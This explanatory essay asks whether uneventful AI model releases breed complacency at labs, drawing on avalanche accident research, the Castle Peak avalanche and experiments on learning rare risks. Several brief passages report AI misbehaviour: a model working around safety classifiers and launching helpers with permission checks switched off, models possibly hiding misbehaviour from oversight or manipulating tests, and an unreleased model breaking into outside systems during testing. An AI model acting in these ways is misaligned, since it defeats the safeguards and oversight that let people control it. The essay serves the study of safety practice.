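# How a clean safety record with weaker AI models can breed complacency about stronger ones

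## What a clean record is and when relying on it becomes complacency

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called labs, build these models, and a lab may release several in a year. When a series of releases causes no serious harm, the labs, their outside testers and the public have some reason to expect the same of the next one. But they may expect it more confidently than they should, because the next model can do things the earlier ones could not. This is an old worry in dangerous work, where a long period without accidents can weaken the habits that prevented them.

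### How a frontier model reaches the public

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of a single model, gives a fairly typical account of training. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, first trained the model on public internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other AI models. Post-training then shaped it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Workers from outside firms help by picking the best of several answers and by trying to provoke bad ones. The lab also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do without them.

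Testing overlaps with the later part of training. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into software or helping to make a biological weapon. Others check whether the model lies, ignores limits or goes along with misuse. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on this model, and outside evaluators ran the rest.

Evaluators can be "outside" a company to different degrees. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, examined the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.2, under an unpaid agreement. It had access to the model through the interface programmers use, along with some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's chief executive wants evaluators to have more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders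 with access similar to an employee's.

The lab then decides what to do with the model by following its safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, has the developer identify the risks, analyze them, and then decide whether they are acceptable. Real frameworks usually base these decisions on thresholds of ability, such as High and Critical in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

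Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also has thresholds, but for each it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil call such a document a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

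Company leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. At OpenAI, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and makes a recommendation to the leadership. At both companies, the people who approve a release also answer for the company's commercial success.

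Governments are increasingly involved in this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the baseline requirements of a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026.

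A lab can also decide to wait. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release one of its internal models, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

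If the answer is yes, the lab releases the model with a system card, which is a report on how the lab tested the model and what it found. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organizations can apply for Mythos, where some of those safeguards are relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next pair.

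The lab monitors the model for as long as it is in use. Classifiers, programs that screen exchanges for dangerous content, block some requests. Staff look for misuse and new ways around the safeguards, and also watch the lab's own use of the model. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started helper programs with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no aim of its own.

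### What an empty incident log can mean

A clean record is a history of deployments in which nobody observed serious harm. It includes the models released, how long each was in use, the kinds of work people gave it, and any minor incidents. The kinds of work matter as much as the time, because a year of answering questions in a chat window is weak evidence about how a model will behave when it runs unattended on a company's servers.

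Labs use such records in their formal arguments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers several models, argues that, given experience with earlier models, the current ones are unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of their behavior and has gone undetected. (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend.) Anthropic's April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview (2026) had already listed "experience with prior models" among its evidence. Such experience is legitimate evidence, but its strength depends on why the record shows no incidents.

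In the best case, a clean record means that no harm occurred even though the model had the ability and opportunity to cause it, and that people looked in the right places and found nothing. Such a record is evidence about the model's behavior or the safeguards around it, though luck may also have contributed.

A record can also look clean because harm occurred and nobody noticed, even if nobody hid anything. A security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Perhaps no one exploited the gap, but during those months Anthropic could have credited a clean record to a safeguard that was partly missing.

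A capable model might also hide what it does. The *Risk Report* claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight on purpose, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. The argument from earlier models relies on those capabilities being weak, since a model that hid its misbehavior well would leave the same clean record as a model that behaved.

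The log may also be empty because no harm was possible. A model that cannot design a new pathogen will not design one, however poor its safeguards are. Under Anthropic's policy, a case that AI systems will not commit sabotage may likewise "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first. This argument is sound for a weak model, but it fails once a model gains the missing capability, and the earlier years without incidents will not have tested the safeguards.

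The same model can have both kinds of record at once. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts who could develop a new one. If that judgment is right, an uneventful year with Mythos 5.1 is some evidence that the safeguards against known weapons work, but no evidence about the safeguards against new ones. Such judgments are getting harder to make. Axios quoted Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before about its internal Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

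### Telling complacency from justified confidence

Complacency means reducing precautions by more than the evidence of lower risk justifies. This definition is more useful than treating complacency as a mood, as people often do, because a mood is hard to prove or deny. To identify complacency, an observer has to know what precautions were in place before and after, what evidence arrived in between, and how large a reduction that evidence could support. People will disagree about the last of these. Under this definition, a lab can drop a safeguard without being complacent if it has learned that the danger is smaller. Cutting tests without a reason is complacent even if the lab's staff feel anxious.

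A driver slows to 20 miles an hour for a blind bend on the way to work. After two hundred mornings without meeting another car, the driver starts taking it at 40. If the council has cut back the hedge and the road ahead is now visible, the change is sensible. If the hedge is still there, the two hundred mornings suggest that the road is quiet at that hour, which might justify a slightly higher speed. But they haven't shortened the car's stopping distance, so most of the extra speed is complacency, even if the driver never crashes.

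In real releases, a lab often loosens one precaution while tightening another. Anthropic let all users have Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws, as it had with Claude Opus 5. It also chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Whether allowing the searches was complacent depends on what Anthropic knew about the harm they do, and the wider margin does not settle that question.

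Relying on a comparison with an earlier model can be sound if the lab tests how similar the two models are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across biology and chemistry tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it already had on its Fable models. That reasoning depends on new measurements of Opus 5.5, and an earlier model's clean record would not be an adequate substitute for them.

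Precautions also need to increase as models become more capable. Two weeks of testing may be ample for a model that answers questions but too little for one that can work alone for days, even though the testing time hasn't been cut.

The suspected sequence is that uneventful releases make people more confident, this confidence leads them to relax their precautions, and a stronger system is then released under the weaker precautions. The sequence can stop at any step, since staff may put a quiet year down to luck, a fixed rule or a law may keep precautions in place however confident people feel, and the next model may turn out to be no more dangerous than the last. But a stronger model can follow quickly. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and the two models were announced only ten weeks apart.

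Complacency can reinforce itself. If a lab reduces its monitoring, it notices fewer problems, so its record looks cleaner and the case for less monitoring appears stronger.

Developers can weaken precautions for other reasons, most obviously competition. Anthropic explains in its policy that it stopped promising to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals do, because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace of development. Anthropic does not cite a good track record in that explanation. Anyone who blames weaker safeguards on a clean record therefore has to show that the record caused the change.

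The record stopped being clean in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal tests, and Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations. The question of complacency remains because none of these incidents was a catastrophe, so people can still say the worst harms have never happened, and because each stronger model starts a new record.

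### Why avalanche terrain is a useful comparison

Skiers who leave the marked runs face a similar problem in learning from experience. The most dangerous avalanches start when a firm slab of snow breaks loose over a weaker layer. That layer is hidden and its strength varies across a slope, so one skier can cross safely and the next can trigger an avalanche. Most trips end well, including many badly judged ones. A skier who reaches the bottom does not find out whether the snow was stable or whether they narrowly missed a weak spot.

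People who ski in avalanche terrain get almost no feedback on their mistakes until an avalanche buries them, whereas a carpenter who makes a bad cut sees it at once and improves. Meanwhile, each good run feels like proof of skill. The snow also changes with every storm, so last week's safe crossing may have been on what is effectively a different slope. A lab that releases a model and sees nothing go wrong is in much the same position.

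The comparison has limits. Skiers mostly risk their own lives and those of their companions, while a lab's mistake can harm people who had no say in it. Snow does not react to being tested, whereas Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. But avalanche researchers have a long record of accidents to study, which AI safety still lacks. Many of the accidents that the researcher Ian McCammon studied involved people with avalanche training.

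## Avalanche accidents among trained skiers on familiar slopes

McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, tried to explain why people who can recognize avalanche danger go into it anyway. His friend Steve had died that way, despite having avalanche training and having visited the area less than a week before. On a stormy day of high danger, Steve and two partners took a popular route, confident that they could stay safe by choosing their line carefully. They met another party, discussed the conditions and agreed that the choice of route was what mattered. Ten minutes later they set off an avalanche on the slope above them. Some people called Steve reckless afterwards, but McCammon, who knew him as a careful man with a young daughter, thought he had believed the slope was safe.

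To see how common this was, McCammon reviewed 715 recreational accidents that happened in the United States between 1972 and 2003. He drew on the records of the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, published accident histories, forecasters' annual reports, newspapers and websites.

### Seven danger signs and four levels of training

For each accident, McCammon calculated an exposure score, roughly the number of obvious danger signs the party faced. He picked seven signs that victims, witnesses and rescuers could all have noticed, so that the score would depend less on who wrote the accident report.

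| Danger sign | What McCammon looked for | Share of the 715 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious path | A visible or already known avalanche path | 82% |
| Recent loading | More than 15 cm of new snow, or wind-blown snow, in the past 48 hours | 66% |
| Terrain trap | Cliffs, gullies or dense trees that made the slide more harmful | 58% |
| Posted hazard | A regional danger rating of considerable, high or extreme | 55% |
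| Recent avalanches | Slides nearby in the past 48 hours | 35% |
| Thaw | Rain or above-freezing air | 20% |
| Unstable snow | Cracking, collapsing or hollow-sounding snow, or poor test results | 17% |

The percentages add up to an average of 3.3 signs per accident. Almost three quarters of the accidents had at least three signs, and McCammon could not rule out all seven in any accident.

He then sorted the parties by the training of their most skilled member, which he could establish for 484 accidents. In 34 percent of them, nobody had any training or showed any awareness of the hazard. In 24 percent, someone knew generally about avalanches, but the party took no precautions. In 28 percent, the most skilled member had basic training, roughly a two-day course. In 15 percent, that member had advanced training, with extensive formal instruction, and paid constant attention to the terrain and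 tested the snow properly.

More than four in ten parties included someone with formal training, and these parties' exposure scores were not significantly lower than those of other parties. McCammon suspected that many people used their training to get into avalanche terrain on dangerous days, when the skiing is often best. Someone who does that knowingly is accepting a risk and isn't necessarily complacent about it.

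The training categories are also slightly circular, because McCammon's definition of basic training included taking precautions before the accident. A skier who had taken a course but ignored what it taught might look untrained in the records.

### Familiarity and the other five traps

McCammon's explanation was that people judge slopes with rules of thumb that serve them well in ordinary life. A heuristic trap is a rule of thumb that usually works but misleads about a particular hazard. He tested six:

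- familiarity, or doing what one has done before in the same place
- consistency, or sticking to an early decision
- acceptance, or taking risks to win other people's approval
- the expert halo, or crediting a leader with avalanche skills the leader may not have
- scarcity, or rushing to reach untracked snow before others do
- social facilitation, or changing how much risk one takes because other people are around

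For each trap, he looked for a cue in the accident record, such as a clear leader or a stated goal, and compared the exposure scores of parties with and without it. He reasoned that if the cue made people less careful, parties with it should have gone ahead despite more danger signs.

A skier who has crossed a slope many times does not work out afresh how to cross it, and on most days does not need to. This habit becomes dangerous when the snow has changed but the slope looks the same. McCammon compared 211 accidents in terrain the party knew with 56 in unfamiliar terrain and found significantly higher exposure scores in the familiar terrain. The difference was largest among parties with advanced training. On familiar slopes, these parties faced more danger signs than they did elsewhere, and about as many as parties with little or no training. McCammon wrote that familiarity "seems to have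 negated some of the benefits of avalanche training."

This finding matters most for the comparison with AI labs because it concerns experts, but it comes from a small part of the data. Only 72 accidents involved parties with advanced training, and McCammon could compare familiar with unfamiliar terrain in only 267 of the 715 accidents. If advanced parties made up 15 percent of the 56 accidents on unfamiliar terrain, as they did of accidents generally, the evidence that they behaved carefully there comes from about eight cases. McCammon also compared six traps across four levels of training, which gives 24 comparisons, and at his 5 percent threshold for significance, about one would come out positive by chance.

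McCammon's earlier paper, *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2002), gives familiarity less prominence. It examined 598 accidents for signs of familiarity, social proof, commitment and scarcity. Its key findings list the last three as significant in many accidents but don't mention familiarity.

Social facilitation, the effect of other people's presence on how someone behaves, depends on that person's confidence. Good skiers ski better under a chairlift, where others can see them, and may also take more risks, while people who doubt their skills tend to hold back. McCammon compared 211 parties that had met other people before their accident with 97 that had met no one. Parties with formal training faced significantly more danger signs if they had met others, while parties without it faced somewhat fewer, though this second difference was only marginally significant.

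The difference between trained and untrained parties is harder to explain by record-keeping than the familiarity result is. If accidents in busy places get fuller reports, scores should rise for both groups. But the difference doesn't show what the skiers were thinking. Other people on a slope may make a confident skier bolder, or the skier may take their presence as proof that the snow is stable, and so rely on someone else's clean record.

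Both cues have some basis in fact, since regular traffic can stabilize a slope and people who know a place know where it tends to slide. McCammon noted that of his six traps, only familiarity and social facilitation might be associated with slightly safer snow, and that parties with advanced training seemed to rely heavily on those two. When the cues were present, such parties faced an average of three to four more danger signs, out of a list of seven, than when they were absent. That is a large increase, although his calculation treats the cues as independent of each other. At least 63 percent of the accidents happened in well-traveled areas, which he took as a warning that such areas are not reliably safe.

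### The missing count of safe trips

McCammon sampled only parties that had accidents. He had no count of the trips that ended safely, so we cannot tell from the number of accidents on familiar slopes whether those slopes are more or less dangerous than unfamiliar ones.

Suppose skiers in a region make 100,000 trips in a winter, and nine out of ten are to slopes they already know. These numbers are invented.

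| | Familiar slopes | Unfamiliar slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths | 9 | 2 |
| Deaths per 10,000 trips | 1 | 2 |

Nine of the eleven deaths, or 82 percent, happen on familiar slopes, but a trip to an unfamiliar slope is twice as deadly. A skier who read a truthful newspaper report that most victims died in places they knew well, and responded by seeking out new terrain, would be in more danger.

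Where McCammon's data record whether the terrain was familiar, 79 percent of accidents happened on familiar terrain, or 3.8 for every one elsewhere. The risk per trip was the same if skiers made 3.8 familiar trips for every unfamiliar one, and lower on familiar slopes if they made more. Most people ski near home and go back to places they like, so a ratio well above 3.8 is quite plausible, but nobody recorded it. The number of accidents alone therefore cannot support McCammon's conclusion that, "given the large number of accidents" in familiar terrain, the highly trained parties must have greatly overestimated how much safer it was.

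Studying only accidents can also distort his comparison of exposure scores, even though the scores count the danger signs present in each accident and do not depend on how many accidents there were. Suppose skiers visit familiar and unfamiliar slopes equally often, and visit each equally often on quiet days with two danger signs and stormy days with five. On unfamiliar slopes, four accidents happen on quiet days and four on stormy days, an average of 3.5 signs. On familiar slopes, local knowledge and regular traffic prevent three of the quiet-day accidents. Neither helps after a big storm, when new snow covers everything, so all four stormy-day accidents still happen. The five remaining accidents average 4.4 signs.

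In this example, familiar slopes are safer and nobody behaves differently on them, yet the exposure score is higher. The effect could be strongest among the best-trained skiers, if they are the ones who make good use of local knowledge on quiet days. McCammon's result may still reflect carelessness, but we cannot distinguish that from this kind of selection using accident records alone.

The scoring method may also give accidents on familiar slopes higher scores, even if the skiers' judgment was no different. A slope can count as an obvious path if it is a known avalanche path, and these paths are more likely to be known where people ski often. Popular areas are also more likely to have a forecaster who posts a danger rating, which would raise the score too.

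Reporting also distorts the data, because slides that reach no one usually go unrecorded, while accidents that lead to a rescue or a hospital visit get into the records. McCammon acknowledged that well-documented accidents tend to have more complete information about both danger signs and trap cues, which would create some correlation between the two even if neither affected the other. He found that parties with more cues present tended to face more danger signs, with a rank correlation of 0.42 overall and 0.56 for advanced parties (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). He argued that correlations this strong, and stronger with more training, were more than a statistical artifact, but he called his conclusions preliminary and said that accident data could show only correlation.

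McCammon's comparison is also hard to apply to clean records because it does not separate the comfort of knowing a place from the lesson people draw when nothing bad has happened there. A slope can be familiar after one visit or fifty, to the whole party or only to its leader, and even to people who know that it slid last winter. A clean record is narrower, since it requires past exposure without observed harm.

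### The 2020 critique and the experiments

Avalanche instructors widely adopted the six traps, usually under the acronym FACETS. In *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) argued that instructors had done so with too little scrutiny. They call McCammon's work seminal and repeat its caveats, and their main criticism is that teachers and later writers forgot those caveats.

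Several of the objections concern the lack of data on trips that ended safely. If trained skiers spend more days in the mountains, they can have more accidents even if training makes each day safer, so a high share of trained victims does not show that training fails. The same problem applies to the traps. If 99 percent of all skiers rely on familiarity, it will turn up in almost every accident and almost every safe trip. McCammon's analysis also treats about thirty years of data as a single period, although equipment, training and forecasting all changed during that time.

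Johnson and colleagues also warn about hindsight. After a slide, investigators know which slope failed and can easily find the signs that pointed to it, whereas the skiers had to judge many slopes, most of which would hold. Accident records also tend to describe what the party did, although one person may have made the decision while the others went along.

The critics say "familiar" is poorly defined. Researchers would have to decide how many visits make a slope familiar and whether the term applies to a single run or a whole drainage. They would also have to record when someone last went there and whether the snow had changed since. Some familiar behavior may involve no judgment of safety, as when a party follows its usual track uphill without thinking.

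Two experiments described in the paper asked skiers about imaginary trips, which avoids the problem of studying only accidents. Furman, Shooter and Schumann (2010) recruited 266 people from introductory avalanche courses in the United States. Each read six short descriptions of a day's skiing and rated how likely they would be to ski the slope. The researchers varied the danger rating and the trap cues, including whether the participant was described as having skied the terrain many times before. The danger rating mattered most, but people were more willing to ski familiar terrain. A clear leader, commitment to the run, untracked snow and meeting other parties also made them more willing. Being in a mixed group of men and women, the cue for acceptance, made no difference.

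Marengo and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment online with 376 people in northern Italy, varying the danger rating, steepness, familiarity, tracks and safety equipment. The danger rating again had the largest effect. Familiarity again made people more willing to ski, but tracks had opposite effects in the two experiments. The Americans were more willing to ski untracked snow, whereas the Italians were more willing to ski a slope that already had tracks. Both reactions make sense, since untracked snow offers better skiing and tracks make a slope look tested, but a single "tracks" trap cannot easily explain both.

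These experiments are better evidence than the accident records that familiarity itself changes people's choices, since the researchers decided which slopes were familiar. But they do not show complacency, because someone who has skied a slope many times knows something about it and may be justified in being modestly more willing to ski it. Showing complacency would require knowing how much safer the slope really was and whether people's willingness rose by more than that justified. The participants were also rating slopes on paper, without fresh powder or waiting friends to influence them. Everyone in Furman's group was taking a beginners' course, so their answers cannot confirm that familiarity affects experts most.

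GPS logs of real trips would help more, because they record uneventful days as well as bad ones. With enough logs, researchers could compare the slopes skiers chose on familiar and unfamiliar ground under the same danger rating. Johnson and colleagues welcome such methods but point out that most studies rely on volunteers. Skiers who share their tracks may be more careful than those who do not.

### Professionals and the Castle Peak avalanche

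McCammon studied people out for recreation. Guides and ski patrollers have more training, but their employer influences where and when they go. A patroller covers much the same slopes after every storm, so nearly all patrol accidents will be on familiar ground whatever causes them. For professionals, it is often more useful to ask what procedures the organization had.

In *State Regulators Hold Mammoth Mountain, CA, Responsible for Fatal 2025 Avalanche*, Kuprianowicz reported that California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, fined the Mammoth Mountain resort $26,810 after an avalanche killed a 25-year-old patroller in February 2025. The agency concluded that the resort lacked the safety protocols its staff needed for known avalanche risks. It looked for the cause in the employer's rules, which a list of personal biases would have missed. Johnson and colleagues also include organizational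 influences among the many factors that affect avalanche decisions. Other researchers have identified as many as 53 factors, so six traps are unlikely to cover the subject.

A much worse accident a year later shows how hard it is to establish what experts were thinking. On February 17, 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak, northwest of Lake Tahoe, buried 13 people in a party of 15 and killed nine, including three guides. The party was returning from a three-day trip run by Blackbird Mountain Guides. According to GearJunkie, the Sierra Avalanche Center had rated the danger high, the storm had brought 40 inches of snow, and recorded winds averaged about 75 miles an hour around the time of the accident.

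SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* quotes the avalanche center's finding that the group passed through a runout zone, the area where sliding snow comes to rest, when an avalanche was "likely to very likely." The skiers did not cross one at a time, as accepted practice requires. The investigators counted human factors and decision-making among the unknowns. They had relied heavily on two survivors who were near the back and had no part in planning the route.

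Blackbird commissioned its own report from Don Sharaf, an avalanche consultant with 35 years in the field. According to Sharaf, the group was among trees on nearly flat ground, with a slope of 10 to 11 degrees. The company's summary, published as South Tahoe Now's *Blackbird Mountain Guides releases preliminary findings on February's fatal avalanche* (2026), describes GPS evidence that the skiers tried two or three times to cross a creek and get farther from the runout zone. The creek would normally have frozen over. According to KALW's *Report sheds more light on California's deadliest-ever avalanche* (2026), they were 50 feet short of their planned route when the snow hit.

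Sharaf also considered why the skiers were so close together. The most likely explanation was that the guides "did not recognize that they were in an avalanche path" (quoted in Gegan, 2026, *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche*). Trees hid the slope above, the ground looked like what they had just crossed, and a phone map can be useless in a blizzard. This inference is reasonable but hard to confirm, because three of the four guides were dead and two of the six survivors declined to comment. The evidence would be the same if the guides had known where they were and kept everyone close to avoid losing them in the storm.

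Cal/OSHA took a harsher view and fined Blackbird $151,300 for seven alleged violations (ABC News, *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after state's deadliest avalanche*, 2026). The largest fine, $81,000, was for failing to correct the "imminent hazard" of traveling in avalanche terrain on a day of high danger. Another $16,200 was for failing to identify and assess avalanche hazards adequately (Hernandez, *Backcountry Guide Company Fined $150K for Castle Peak Avalanche*, 2026). The agency called the failure to correct the hazard willful. According to GearJunkie, the legal definition of "willful" includes that the employer knew of a hazardous condition and made no reasonable effort to eliminate it. Blackbird appealed, saying it had complied fully with the rules. By November it had closed (Quarnstrom, *Backcountry Guide Company Behind Tahoe Avalanche Tragedy Closes Business*, 2026).

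Sharaf and Cal/OSHA may both be right about what people knew, though they seem to disagree. A guide can know that the region is dangerous without knowing that the next hundred yards lie under a loaded slope. Sharaf was asking whether the guides recognized one particular path through the trees, while Cal/OSHA was asking whether the company should have had staff in avalanche terrain at all that day, when anyone could read the danger rating.

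Talk of psychological traps began well before Sharaf finished. AspectAvy's *Final Breakdown of the 2026 Tahoe Tragedy* (2026), a certified guide's video from March, included "human factor traps" in its explanation and called for fixed stop-and-go rules. In the first days after the avalanche, Bruce Tremper, a former director of the Utah Avalanche Center, had told Good Morning America that it would not yet be fair to second-guess the guides.

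These findings do not establish that familiarity caused the deaths. The company said that its guides had years of experience, but that does not show that they knew this drainage well or that knowing it made them careless. The party had expert leaders, a destination and a day to be home, all of which match the traps, but so does nearly every guided trip, including those that end without incident.

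Even McCammon's exposure score would be hard to apply. The new snow and the posted rating would clearly count as danger signs, but it is less clear whether there was an "obvious path." The avalanche center's satellite image outlines in red where the snow came down, though by Sharaf's account the guides standing there in the storm could not easily have seen the path. An obvious path was the most common danger sign in McCammon's study, present in 82 percent of accidents, and in many of those, too, someone judged it obvious after the slide.

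## What uneventful experience does to judgment and attention

Accident records don't show how much of skiers' confidence on a familiar slope comes from knowing it and how much comes from never having been hurt there. Laboratory experiments can come closer to separating the two, because researchers set the true odds and control what each person sees. These experiments suggest that a history without accidents changes both how dangerous something seems and how well people look for the danger.

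### Why many experienced people have never seen a disaster

Suppose every trip carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, and the outcome of one trip has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through 50 trips without a disaster is 0.99^50, so about 61 percent of people who take 50 trips will see none. Only luck separates them from the others, since everyone runs the same risk.

| Chance of disaster per trip | No disaster after 50 trips | After 200 trips | After 1,000 trips |
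|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 2% | almost nobody |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | almost nobody |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | under 1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Skill affects who keeps a clean record, but less than one might hope. Suppose half of skiers are careful and run a 0.5 percent risk per trip, while the other half are careless and run a 2 percent risk. After 50 trips, nearly a third of the skiers with clean records are careless. A clean record is some evidence of care, but a careless skier will probably find their own as convincing as a careful skier does.

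Professionals spend far more time exposed. Landrø, Hetland and colleagues (2020), in *Avalanche decision-making frameworks*, surveyed 100 avalanche experts, who averaged 28 years of backcountry skiing and 50 days a season, with 73 percent of those days in avalanche terrain. That is roughly 1,000 days each in avalanche terrain. If the risk of a serious accident were 1 in 1,000 per day, more than a third of people with that much exposure would still have a clean record. For fatal accidents, every expert still alive to give advice has a clean record.

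Precautions take time or effort every time. Digging a pit to examine the snow might take half an hour, so a skier who skips it gets more skiing on nearly every day. A tester who leaves out a slow check likewise saves time when the release goes well. Both can get used to skipping a precaution without believing it is useless, because they notice again and again that leaving it out was pleasant and did no harm.

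### Learning the odds by sampling them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who learned about it by trying. The researchers asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and were not told the odds. Each press produced one outcome, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

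One pair of options looks a lot like a safety decision. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lose nothing. Accepting the certain loss is like taking a precaution, and it loses slightly less on average (3 points against 3.2). Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had sampled the buttons.

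Across six such pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Rare events, good or bad, had less influence on the students who sampled than the true probabilities warranted. A taste for risk would not explain the results, because only 12 percent of these students chose a 1-in-40 chance of winning 32 points, compared with 64 percent of those who read the odds.

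Part of the explanation is that people stopped sampling early. The typical student pressed 15 times, or about seven times per button, and seven draws will miss a 10 percent event 48 percent of the time. In the pair with the rare loss, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than its true odds predicted, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took it. Recent draws also counted for more, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few. The outcomes in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 percent of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59 percent.

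Psychologists disagree about how much of this effect is due to sampling error. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attribute the result to it, arguing that people ignored the rare event because few of them had met it often enough. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* but argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The rare-loss pair gives the objection some support. Among students who met the loss at least as often as expected, 46 percent gambled, not far above the 36 percent who gambled after reading the odds, though these groups are tiny.

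The dispute affects how a lab should respond. Accurate figures or other people's accident reports should help if people underrate a danger only because they haven't encountered it, but the figures may not be enough if people also discount dangers they have encountered.

Staff at AI labs have written estimates of risk, unlike students in an experiment who must learn the odds by pressing unmarked buttons. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) tested something closer to the labs' position in *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*. Everyone in the study was told the full odds and made repeated choices, but only some people saw the outcome of each choice. Those who saw outcomes gave rare events less weight than those who did not. However, the researchers' modeling suggested that feedback had moved people closer to the true odds, because people who only read about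 a rare event tend to give it too much weight, so some loss of fear with experience may be a correction.

All of these experiments involved small sums of money and events that were not very rare. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare, and their rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5 percent. Sampling error alone would leave nearly everyone with no experience of a catastrophe whose probability is one in many thousands.

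### Kind and wicked environments

Experience makes people better at many things, but the psychologist Robin Hogarth argued in *Educating Intuition* (2001) that this depends on the feedback they get. Practice improves judgment in a "kind" learning environment, where feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate. In a "wicked" one, where feedback is missing or misleading, practice may only make people more confident.

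Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He diagnosed patients by feeling their tongues, and he went from one bed to the next without washing his hands. Many of the patients later developed typhoid because he had infected them. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, and more practice would have made him more confident and more dangerous.

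Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later refined the idea in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. They distinguished the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned, and called an environment kind if the two match. Even plentiful and accurate feedback can therefore mislead people if the situation it comes from differs in an important way from the one where they apply it.

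Avalanche terrain is a hard place to learn from experience, because skiers get little feedback from the snow and it changes with the weather. According to WildSnow, a ski-touring site, the Colorado forecaster Blase Reardon called a talk on backcountry skiing "The Wicked Environment" because so much of what matters is hidden and skiers may get no second chance. He advised skiers not to try to outsmart the danger and to choose terrain so as "not to lose".

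A lab's work includes both kind and wicked learning environments. An engineer who changes a classifier can run it on thousands of known examples and see within hours whether it blocks more of them. A judgment that a new model would not help someone build a weapon gets no such feedback, and a quiet year afterwards might mean that the judgment was right or that nobody capable tried. The same people often do both kinds of work, so confidence gained on the quick, measurable problems could naturally spread to the others, although none of these studies tested AI developers.

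### Lucky escapes that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a last barrier held. It should be more informative than an uneventful day, because it exposes a weakness without causing a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often take it as evidence of safety instead.

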